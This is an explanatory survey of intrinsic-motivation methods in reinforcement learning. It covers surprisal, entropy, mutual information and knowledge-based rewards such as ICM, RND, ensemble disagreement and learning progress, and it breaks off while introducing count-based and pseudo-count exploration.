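# Knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning, and the measures of surprise they use

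## Exploration without a task reward, and the quantities that measure surprise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a task, such as points in a game or distance covered by a simulated robot. Intrinsic motivation replaces or supplements this reward with one that the agent computes from its own experience, for example from how badly it predicted what happened next. It is meant to make the agent explore when the task gives little guidance, or before anyone has set a task. Researchers commonly sort the methods into three families, knowledge-based, data-based and competence-based, by the quantity they reward.

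In the standard description of reinforcement learning, an agent at each step is in a state s (the position of a robot's joints, say) and takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s,a). The agent also receives a numerical reward at each step. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and its goal is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). Many algorithms also discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

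### When the task reward is too rare to learn from

Most popular reinforcement-learning algorithms are good at improving on rewards they have already found but poor at finding new ones. Srinivas and Abbeel's ICML tutorial *Unsupervised Learning for RL* (2021) described them as mostly optimisers with only modest exploration. One common exploration method, ε-greedy, has the agent take a random action a small fraction of the time.

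Undirected exploration is enough when nearly every action earns a reward, but it fails when rewards are sparse. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent moves between rooms and picks up keys and torches, and it earns a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, use the game to explain that undirected exploration almost never succeeds in such cases because the agent has no local indication of how to improve its policy until it receives its first reward. Suppose the first reward requires one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four options for each move. An agent acting at random has one chance in 4^20, or about a trillion, of producing that sequence on a given attempt.

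The obvious fix is for a human to add smaller rewards along the way, which researchers call reward shaping. This can easily go wrong. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Shaping is safe when the bonus is γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ(s) scores how promising a state is. This bonus changes the total reward only by a constant, so the best policy doesn't change. But someone still has to supply Φ. In a navigation task, a good Φ is based on something like the length of the shortest path to the goal, and Aubret and colleagues point out that anyone who can compute that has already solved the task.

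An intrinsic reward can be defined without knowledge of the task. The intrinsic reward, r_int, is usually combined with the extrinsic reward that defines the task, r_ext, in a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises r. According to Aubret and colleagues, an extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, regardless of the agent's history. An intrinsic reward typically depends on that history, so the same room can earn the agent a large reward on the first visit and almost nothing on the hundredth.

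### Pre-training and fine-tuning

When β is zero, the agent learns for a while with no task reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, has two phases. In pre-training, the agent starts from randomly initialised neural networks, acts, stores each transition (s, a, s') in a memory buffer, and updates its policy on the intrinsic reward alone, for up to two million steps. In fine-tuning, the agent keeps its networks, empties its buffer, and has 100,000 steps to learn a task from the task's extrinsic reward. The score is how well it performs at the end of fine-tuning, and every new task starts from the same pre-trained networks.

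Pre-training an agent without a task reward is modelled on the practice in language and vision, where a network first trains on large amounts of unlabelled data and then needs few labelled examples. Laskin and colleagues point out that pre-training in language or vision only has to learn a representation of the data, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent also has to learn behaviour. The agent also gathers its own data, so the intrinsic reward affects what it learns from by influencing where it goes.

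Quick fine-tuning is only one way to measure the success of pre-training. Srinivas and Abbeel listed several others, including performance on a task with no further training, the diversity of the agent's skills, the usefulness of the data it collects, and the accuracy of its learned model of the environment. The choice of measure can favor some methods over others. For example, a method that rewards wide coverage has an advantage when coverage is the measure. They also doubted that capable agents will eventually learn in two strictly separate phases. Children, for comparison, do not spend years learning alone before adapting to adult life. They expected agents to benefit from a mixture that includes some human feedback and some passive data, but considered pure pre-training worth studying because progress on it would also help in that mixed setting.

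Pre-training and exploration during a task are closely related, because an agent that has a task but has not yet received a reward is in the same position as one with no task. Srinivas and Abbeel remarked that it is often arbitrary which of the two settings an idea first appears in.

### Surprisal, entropy and mutual information

The intrinsic reward must be a number, and most of the candidates come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty. Its basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the agent's model gave a picture probability 1/8 and the screen then shows that picture, the surprisal is −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. A picture with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0.

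Entropy, H, is the average surprisal of a random quantity under its own distribution:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Suppose the screen shows one of four pictures at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the average weighted by probability is the entropy, 1.75 bits. Four equally likely pictures would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. A screen that always shows the same picture has an entropy of zero.

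Surprisal depends on the agent's model, while entropy depends only on how often the screen shows each picture. An agent that wrongly believed the four pictures to be equally likely would record 2 bits of surprisal at every draw, 0.25 bits more than the entropy. Watching the screen and learning the true frequencies removes this excess, but an average of 1.75 bits remains however long the agent watches. This causes considerable trouble for methods that reward surprisal itself.

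Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the entropy left in X, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Take a panel with four buttons and four lamps, and an agent that presses each button equally often. Everything depends on the wiring.

| Wiring | Entropy of the lamp | Entropy left once the button is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
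| Each button lights its own lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two buttons share one pair of lamps and two share the other; chance picks the lamp within the pair | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Every button lights a lamp at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Every button lights the same lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The panel with random wiring and the panel that always lights the same lamp both have zero mutual information between the button pressed and the lamp that lights. Random wiring makes the lamp independent of the button, while the other panel's outcome never varies. Mutual information is high only when the agent uses a variety of actions and the outcomes vary depending on which action it takes. If the agent pressed only one button of the well-wired panel, it would see only one lamp, and the mutual information would drop from 2 bits to zero.

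Mutual information is symmetrical, so knowing the lamp reduces uncertainty about the button exactly as much as the reverse. Someone watching only the lamps of the well-wired panel could name every button pressed. Many papers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes only the unit.

### Where the three names come from

The idea of intrinsic motivation came into machine learning from psychology. In the 1950s some psychologists tried to explain curiosity and play as drives like hunger, but the explanation fit poorly, since exploring does not relieve a bodily deficit as eating does. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* (Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow, 2018) also describes an experiment in which monkeys worked on a complex puzzle with no reward on offer. Some later theories held that people are motivated by a mismatch between what they expect and what they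 perceive, and that moderate novelty attracts them most. Others held that people are motivated by the wish to affect the world and become competent at doing so.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, tried to translate these theories into rewards for a reinforcement-learning agent. They found the psychological accounts too loose to implement and in places inconsistent, so they proposed a formal typology of possible rewards instead. In a follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they distinguished "intrinsic" from "internal", which are often confused. A child who does homework to get a dream job one day has an internal motive, since nobody else is pushing, but the motive is extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. They define a motive as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information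 is about. This includes looking for surprising situations of any kind, but not looking for food or, by the same rule, a robot's drive to keep its battery full.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology had three classes. Knowledge-based motivation compares what the agent predicted or expected with what it then observed. Competence-based motivation measures how nearly the agent reached a goal it set itself. Morphological motivation depends only on relations among the agent's sensor and motor signals over a short stretch of time, such as how strongly they vary together, and not on anything the agent has learned. Khan and colleagues, who call the paper the most commonly cited survey of the subject, summarize the first two classes as what an agent "knows" and what it "can do". Oudeyer and Kaplan separated these two because being able to predict what happens in a situation may have little to do with being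 able to change it. They thought hardly anyone had explored the competence-based kind at the time.

The knowledge-based class was very wide. It included prediction error, the distance between the predicted and observed outcomes, and a reward for rare events, C·(1 − P(e)), where P(e) is the agent's estimate of the probability of event e and C is a constant. This reward increases less than surprisal as rare events become rarer. When the probability falls from 1/8 to 1/1000, the reward rises from 0.875C to 0.999C, while surprisal rises from 3 bits to about 10. The class even included empowerment, the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and a later state, although empowerment is more naturally a measure of control than of knowledge.

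In their 2021 ICML tutorial, Srinivas and Abbeel cited the 2007 typology and gave their own list. They kept the knowledge-based and competence-based types, dropped the morphological type, and added a data-based type for the entropy, or coverage, of the data an agent collects. They also moved rewards for rarely visited states to the data-based type and empowerment to the competence-based type.

Srinivas and Abbeel said this classification was not the only possible one. They also suggested that data might be the most fundamental thing to reward, because data can yield knowledge and knowledge can yield competence. But an agent rewarded only for varied data has the least idea, while collecting it, of how useful the data will be.

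Laskin and colleagues used the three terms to classify eight methods in their benchmark, crediting the tutorial in a footnote, but the boundaries between the types changed again. Random network distillation, which rewards an agent's error in predicting the output of a randomly initialised network, is classed as data-based in the tutorial and knowledge-based in the benchmark. Other classifications are also still in use. Murphy uses two types, knowledge-based and goal-based, and counts novelty bonuses as knowledge-based. A review of robotics work, *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, also counts novelty as knowledge-based, but its second type is competence-based. Aubret and colleagues divide the field into surprise, novelty and skill-learning, which are close to the tutorial's three types.

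Because the boundaries between these categories are not sharp, the quantity a method rewards is a better guide to it than its category name. Knowledge-based methods reward prediction error, or a related measure of what the agent's model does not yet capture, and aim to learn how the world works. Data-based methods reward state entropy, the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits, and aim to collect varied experience. Competence-based methods, in the form the benchmark tests, reward the mutual information between the states the agent reaches and a skill, which is a label z that selects one of its behaviours. They aim to learn a set of behaviours the agent can use at will.

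People use the word "surprise" for all three types of intrinsic motivation, but not consistently. Srinivas and Abbeel applied it only to the knowledge-based type. Oudeyer and Kaplan had earlier described the search for surprising situations as the typical case of intrinsic motivation in general, and called the reward that grows with prediction error "predictive novelty motivation". The same quantity is therefore called "novelty" in one scheme and "surprise" in the other, even though something new need not be surprising, since an agent can accurately predict what it will find in a room it has never entered.

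## Knowledge-based methods reward what the agent's model predicts badly

A knowledge-based agent keeps a model of its environment and earns intrinsic reward where that model predicts badly. The argument is that an accurate model helps with almost any later task, and that an agent improves its model fastest by going where it has the most to learn. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber gives the example of a baby. Even when it needs neither food nor warmth, a baby experiments with its eyes, fingers and tongue to learn what each movement does, which makes planning easier when it does want something. It soon loses interest in what it already understands. It also loses interest in what it cannot understand at all, which has been much harder to reproduce in a machine.

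### From rewarding error to rewarding improvement

In 1990 Schmidhuber described an agent with two recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. One network, the world model, predicted the agent's next sensory inputs from its past actions and inputs. The other chose the actions, and part of its reward was proportional to the world model's errors. This works only if the model improves wherever its errors are large, which Schmidhuber later called an optimistic assumption. Errors stay large where the environment is random or where its regularities are too complicated for the model to learn. An agent that seeks errors can spend all its time in such places and learn nothing.

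His 1991 follow-up rewarded the reduction of error, known as learning progress. If C(p, h) is the total error of model p on the history h, the reward for a round of learning is

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Both models must predict the same history, including the newest observation. Otherwise the error could fall simply because the agent had moved somewhere easier to predict.

Schmidhuber illustrates the difference with a room of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains a generator of white noise. An agent that seeks error prefers the blue boxes, because its predictions there never improve. An agent that seeks learning progress gets no reward from them and learns to open the next unopened red box. This reward can also guide the agent to places it has never visited, because the agent can learn that red boxes in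 general are worth opening.

Whether a pattern is learnable depends on the learner. The digits of π look random to a model that predicts each digit from the statistics of the previous few, although a short program can generate them. The model would make no progress in predicting the digits, so the agent would treat π like a blue box.

Computing learning progress exactly means retesting the old and new models on everything the agent has observed, and that history keeps growing, so the 1991 agents used approximations. In one, a second network estimated how reliable the model's predictions were, and the reward was the change in that estimate. In another, a second network learned to predict how much learning would change the model's output. Noise gives the model widely varying targets, but in the long run these barely change its parameters, so the second network learned to predict little change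 where observations were noisy. A 1995 version rewarded the distance between the model's probabilities for possible next events before and after an observation.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Deep learning researchers returned to prediction error as a reward, mainly because it takes little computation. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) acknowledged learning progress as a possible solution but knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the model has to predict.

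Their example is an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. A model that predicts the next image pixel by pixel will always get the leaves wrong, so the agent will always find them interesting, although they make no difference to it. Pathak and colleagues divided the causes of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as another driver's car), and things that do neither, such as the leaves. They wanted the model to predict the first two and ignore the leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works in four steps:

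1. An encoder, φ, turns each state into a short list of numbers called features. In their experiments a state was four small greyscale images, and φ(s) had 288 numbers.
2. An inverse model receives φ(s) and φ(s') and guesses which action a the agent took between them. The encoder and inverse model train together to make this guess accurate.
3. A forward model receives φ(s) and a and predicts the next features, φ̂(s').
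4. The intrinsic reward is the error of this prediction, where η is a scaling constant:

r_int = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s') − φ(s')‖²

The inverse model filters out irrelevant details such as the position of a leaf. That position does not help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026), only the inverse model's loss trains the encoder, while the forward model treats φ(s') as a fixed target. If the encoder were also trained to make forward prediction easy, it could map every state to the same features. The forward model would then predict perfectly, and the reward would always be zero.

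It is less clear that the encoder will keep information about the other driver's car, because an approaching car can affect the agent but is little help in predicting which way the agent just turned. Training the inverse model therefore encourages the encoder to represent what the agent controls much more strongly than things outside its control that can affect it.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze in the game VizDoom, where the only extrinsic reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started about 350 well-chosen steps from the vest, neither a standard agent nor one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels ever found it. The ICM agent found it in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three they ran. From a start 270 steps away, the ICM and pixel-error agents both succeeded, but only the ICM agent kept a perfect score when white noise replaced 40% of the image.

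They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from reaching unfamiliar parts of the level. It could not get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. An agent that has never crossed the pit gets no signal that anything lies beyond it, so curiosity only partly solved the sparse-reward problem from the previous section.

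The inverse model also covers only one time step. Aubret and colleagues point out that if pressing a switch opens a door several seconds later, the features may leave out the door. And the filter does not remove randomness that the agent's own actions trigger, such as random images on a television whose channels the agent can change.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, noted that neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Almost any prediction problem can therefore be used to detect unfamiliar states, so they looked for one with as few unwanted sources of error as possible.

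Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network, f, starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor, f̂, trains on the states the agent visits and tries to reproduce the target's output. The reward is its error:

r_int = ‖f̂(s') − f(s')‖²

The target maps each state to a fixed, arbitrary list of numbers, which the predictor can learn only by training on that state or similar ones.

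Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the correct answer is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to represent the answer, or training has failed to find the best available model. Only the lack of examples should earn an exploration reward. RND avoids errors from randomness because its target always gives the same answer for the same input, and it avoids errors from limited capacity if the predictor can represent the target, but errors from failed training remain.

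The predictor's error can measure novelty only if training does not make the predictor a perfect copy of the target, which would have zero error even in states the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on images of the digit 0, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell gradually as the number of examples rose, so ordinary training had not produced a perfect copy, and the error reflected how familiar the digit was.

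The target cannot adapt to its inputs, so its output may hardly vary if they are badly scaled. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each input, divided by a running standard deviation, and clipped the result to the range −5 to 5.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with only the RND reward consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the game's own reward added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. In one episode, the intrinsic reward jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up a torch for the first time. These were sensible events to notice, but the predictor has no information about what any action does. This helps explain why the classifications disagree about where RND belongs.

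### Disagreement among several models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, borrowed an idea from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a human should label. One approach is to train a committee of classifiers and ask for labels on the examples they disagree about. In their method, the committee consists of forward models, and the agent collects its own labels by acting.

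The agent trains K forward models, f₁ to f_K, to predict the next state from the current state and action. Pathak and colleagues used five. Each starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience, so that the models do not all make the same guesses. The reward is the variance of their predictions around the average prediction, f̄:

r_int(s, a) = (1/K) · Σ ‖f_k(s,a) − f̄(s,a)‖²

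In familiar territory, the models have all been trained on enough data to make nearly the same prediction. In unfamiliar territory, their predictions differ. If the outcome is random, each model learns to predict the average outcome, because that minimises its squared error. The predictions are still wrong, but they agree, so the reward for disagreement disappears. Pathak and colleagues confirmed this in a small test with random images, in which the reward for prediction error stayed high.

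The reward must use the variance of the models' predictions. An agent rewarded for the variance of their errors did significantly worse on Atari games, because two models can be wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, which makes the size of their errors equal even though their predictions differ.

The formula also contains no s', so the agent can calculate the reward for an action before taking it, whereas ICM's reward can be calculated only afterwards. The agent can therefore adjust its policy by differentiating the reward directly, much as one trains an ordinary neural network, instead of estimating by trial and error which actions earn high reward. Pathak and colleagues used this on a real robot arm with objects on a table. After 700 interactions, 67% of its actions touched objects it had not trained on, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained by trial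 and error with prediction error as its reward. Since the two trained agents differed in both reward and training method, the result does not show how much disagreement itself contributed. Pathak and colleagues also limited the direct method to short tasks, because models that predict many steps of images ahead were hard to train.

Disagreement takes more compute to run. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Disagreement's ensemble had 26.47 million parameters, about ten times the 2.65 million in ICM's dynamics model.

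### The two parts of a prediction error

The differences between these rewards become clearer when the error is split into parts. Let p(s'|s,a) be the true probability of the next state and q(s'|s,a) the probability the agent's model gives it. The agent's expected surprisal is −Σ p log q. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p gives

expected surprisal = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the environment's response to the action. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the previous section's four-picture example, it is the excess of 0.25 bits, the only part that learning can remove.

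Most deep-learning methods use squared error instead of surprisal, but the same split applies. If the model treats the next state as a bell curve of fixed width around its prediction ŝ', the surprisal is half the squared error plus a constant. With m as the true average outcome,

E‖s' − ŝ'‖² = E‖s' − m‖² + ‖m − ŝ'‖²

Suppose a lamp is on at random half the time, and the model must predict its state as a number, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the model trains.

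With an ensemble, one can split the error of the average model once more:

average squared error = noise + ‖m − f̄‖² + disagreement

The middle term is the error the models share. Disagreement leaves out the noise, which is its main advantage, but it also leaves out this shared error. Five networks too small to represent how a bunch of keys moves may all make the same poor prediction, and the agent will then stop exploring the keys even if a larger network could have learned more.

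Learning progress removes the effect of noise by subtracting the new model's expected surprisal from the old model's. The old model's expected surprisal is H(p) + KL(p‖q_old), and the new model's is H(p) + KL(p‖q_new). The noise term H(p) cancels, leaving KL(p‖q_old) − KL(p‖q_new), which is how much closer the model has come to the true distribution p.

| Reward | What happens to the noise | What the agent is left seeking |
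|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the raw state | It stays in the reward | Noise and model error together |
| ICM | It drops out if the features omit it | Error about the features, plus noise the agent's own actions trigger |
| RND | The target has none | Error in copying an arbitrary function of the state |
| Disagreement | It drops out once the models learn the same average | Differences among the models |
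| Learning progress | It cancels on average | A recent fall in model error |

In a deterministic environment, H(p) is zero, so prediction error measures only the model's inaccuracy. This helps explain why such a crude reward worked well in video games, many of which are nearly deterministic.

### Information gain, and why disagreement approximates it

The quantity that best matches the idea of having the most to learn is information gain, the amount an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Let θ stand for the true dynamics, which the agent does not know but has beliefs about. The expected information gain from taking action a in state s is

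IG(s,a) = H(s'|s,a) − E_θ[H(s'|s,a,θ)]

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about the next state, given its current beliefs about θ. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew the true dynamics. The difference is the mutual information between the next state and θ. Mutual information is symmetrical, so this difference also equals the expected KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about θ after and before the observation.

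An agent has two buttons, each of which lights one of two lamps. It knows that the left button always lights the same lamp, but not which one, and that the right button lights a lamp at random. Before the first press, it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome of either button, so a reward for surprisal treats them alike. If it knew the dynamics, it would have 0 bits of uncertainty about the left button but still 1 bit about the right. The first press of the left button therefore gives the agent 1 bit of information about the dynamics, while later presses of it and all presses of the right button give none.

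Calculating this exactly requires a probability for every possible θ, which is infeasible when θ is the weights of a large network. VIME approximates it with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights. Aubret and colleagues note that VIME has shown advantages only in simple environments, and they suspect that uncertainty about weights is hard to estimate well.

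An ensemble of models gives a rougher but more practical approximation. Each model can represent one guess at the true dynamics. The first term of the formula becomes the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, and the second becomes the average entropy of their separate predictions, so the information gain measures how much the models disagree. If all the models predict the same 50–50 chance, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half the models are certain of one lamp and half are certain of the other, the averaged prediction is still 50–50, but each model's entropy is zero, so the gain is 1 bit.

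The variance used by Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta simplifies this further, and one can work out when the simplification is harmless. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the average outcome form a bell curve with variance v, and the outcome itself has noise with variance σ². Then

IG = ½ · log₂(1 + v/σ²)

The disagreement reward is roughly v. It ranks actions in the same order as the information gain when the noise is equally strong everywhere, but the two can differ considerably when the noise varies. With v = 1, the gain is 0.5 bits if the noise variance σ² is 1, but less than 0.05 bits if σ² is 15, because a single observation that noisy provides little information about the average. The disagreement reward is the same in both cases. It eventually stops favoring noisy places, but overrates them until the models have converged.

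RND is closely related to disagreement. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, RND's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. In this limit, the ensemble's variance depends only on the training inputs, not on the target outputs. This helps explain why the error in predicting an arbitrary target can show which inputs an agent knows little about. Real networks violate the proof's assumptions because they have finite width and learn new features during training, so the equality is only a guide to how RND behaves in practice.

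### Estimating learning progress with modern networks

Several recent methods try to measure learning progress with less computation. One, called γ-Progress, compares the forward model with a copy whose weights lag behind, and rewards the agent where the current model predicts better than the copy. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which simulates a zebrafish, the copy's weights move 1% of the way towards the current model's at each update.

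Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replaced the older model with a prediction of its error. In their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, the agent records the logarithm of its forward model's squared error after each step, which can be called ε. An error model, g, trains on errors from before the latest update, and so learns how large an error to expect from the previous model for a given state and action. The reward is the expected old error minus the actual new one:

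r_int = g(s,a) − ε

On pure noise, the two are equal on average. Hou and colleagues argue that the agent needs the expected error because comparing with one particular old model can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something.

They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. Their theorem shows, for a simplified model of error, that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and that the two reach zero together. This result is useful but weaker than the name suggests, because a larger reward could still accompany a smaller gain.

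Without noise, the results were mixed. In a version of MountainCar, a simple control problem, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5% of the state space, less than the 91.2% covered by an ensemble. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. Subtracting one error from another protects against noise, but without noise it can guide exploration less effectively than disagreement within an ensemble.

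Another approach relies on in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to examples in its input, or context, without any training steps that change its weights. Large sequence models, the kind of network behind chatbots, can learn this way. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether an agent could measure learning progress just by comparing such a model's predictions with and without a given observation in its context.

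They assumed an ideal in-context learner, whose predictions are exactly those of an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. For this learner, expected surprisal is information gain plus the entropy of the noise. The classic learning-progress reward instead asks how much better the model would predict a transition after learning from it:

r_int = log q_new(s'|s,a) − log q_old(s'|s,a)

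An agent can retrain an ordinary network and then have it predict the move from s to s' again. This is generally not possible with an in-context learner, because once s' is in its context, it predicts what follows s'. There is no simple way to make it predict from s again while keeping what it learned.

Elmoznino and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding the agent more when an observation s' makes the rest of the episode easier to predict. To calculate the reward, the agent compares how well its model predicts all the later states in the episode with s' visible in the context and with s' hidden.

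Knowing where the agent is now helps to predict where it will be next, even if the agent already knows the dynamics perfectly. This reward wrongly counts that help as learning, and keeps doing so however long the episode lasts. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of the in-context learner's predictions has an average equal to the true information gain in every environment.

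The difficulty disappears when each outcome depends on the agent's action and the unknown dynamics but not on the previous state, as in a series of separate experiments. The agent can then compute the classic reward by using the model to predict the result of repeating the same action. On average, the information gain is at least as large as the forward-looking reward and at most as large as the classic reward, and both rewards approach it as the amount of data grows.

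They tested this on three problems of that type: estimating an unknown function from measurements, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and discovering the rules by which potions transform stones. In the function problem, where measurements were much noisier in some regions than in others, both learning-progress rewards did as well as training directly on the accuracy of the final estimate, but surprisal did worse than choosing measurements at random. In ordinary Mastermind, which has no noise, surprisal was nearly optimal. When one colour gave corrupted feedback, surprisal again did worse than random guessing, but the learning-progress rewards still worked.

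These results are encouraging for automated experiments, but the negative theorem applies to most mazes, games and robots, because their next state depends on the current one. The in-context learner also had to train beforehand on many random episodes from the same family of environments. A curious agent gathers quite different data, so Elmoznino and colleagues expect the learner's predictions to get worse.

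### What happens when the reward fades

All these rewards tend to shrink as the agent learns, which is usually desirable. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding an intrinsic reward changes the agent's problem, so a bonus that never disappears can steer the agent away from the best policy for the task. They prove that bonuses for information gain go to zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. Prediction error has no such guarantee because its noise term remains.

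But a shrinking reward is harder to learn from. Reinforcement-learning algorithms usually estimate an action's value, the total reward that will follow it, and update that estimate gradually. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) explains that a falling bonus keeps changing the values the algorithm is trying to estimate, while its estimates still reflect old bonuses. An agent may keep returning to a corridor because it was once surprising, even though its model now predicts the corridor well.

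The reward can also run out too early. Pathak and colleagues trained an ICM agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on that level with curiosity alone, the average fell to 97. The agent could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its policy gradually got worse. The researchers compared this to boredom. On the second level, where the agent still had plenty to learn, the same kind of extra training raised the average from 32 to 466.

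The lost reward can return if the agent reaches a new area. In Hou and colleagues' *Montezuma's Revenge* experiment, the reward for learning progress declined as the agent exhausted familiar areas, then jumped at around 20 million steps when it entered a new region.

A common remedy is to rescale the reward. Burda and colleagues divided RND's reward by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns varied, and estimated the values of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards separately. *InDRiVE* (2025), which applies ICM, RND and disagreement to simulated driving, also subtracts a running average. Rescaling keeps the reward large enough to learn from, but partly undoes its decline as the agent's predictions improve. Subtracting the average rewards a transition for being less predictable than other recent ones, even if the agent predicts all of them well.

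According to *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), RND's rewards are also uneven across states before training starts, and after long training they become inconsistent in a way that hinders deep exploration. To fix this, the paper proposes having the predictor learn from a random distribution of targets instead of a single one. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) similarly samples the target's output from a normal distribution, which allows a mathematical analysis of how the reward converges.

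*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) addresses the problem of a reward that changes during training by adding the statistics that determine the bonus to the agent's state. For example, if the bonus depends on how often the agent has visited each place, the agent also sees the table of visit counts, so the reward is a fixed function of what it sees. This improved exploration with several rewards based on visit counts and state entropy. It would be harder to do for ICM or disagreement, because their rewards depend on all the weights of a changing neural network, which no short table can summarise.

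## Data-based methods reward states the agent has rarely visited

A data-based agent earns intrinsic reward for reaching states that are rare in its own experience, whether or not it could have predicted them. Liu and Abbeel (2021) argue in *Behavior From the Void* that when the later task is unknown, exploration has to reach, with high probability, any state that task might reward. The agent should therefore collect data that cover as much of the state space as possible.

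State entropy quantifies this aim. If d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s, the state entropy H(d) is the average surprisal, −log d(s), over the agent's visits. Suppose an agent in a four-room house spends 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of its time in the hall, kitchen, cellar and attic. Its state entropy is 1.75 bits, the same as for the screen with four pictures. If the reward for each visit is its surprisal, the agent gets 1 bit in the hall and 3 in the attic, so it has a reason to visit the attic more often. When it divides its time equally, the reward is 2 bits in every room and the entropy is at its maximum.

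### Counts and pseudo-counts

The simplest way to reward rare states is to count visits. A classic method adds a bonus of β/√N(s,a) to the task reward, where N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s and β is a constant. The bonus uses a square root because uncertainty about an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus tracks how unsure the agent still is about the action. Theorists can prove a limit on how far an agent using this bonus falls short of the best policy.

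Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that counting fails in large environments because an agent rarely sees the same state twice. Nearly every count is zero, so counts can't be used to tell which states are more novel than others. They replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which the agent calculates from a density model. This model estimates how likely each state is to occur, given the states seen so far. Unlike a forward model, it ignores the order of the states.

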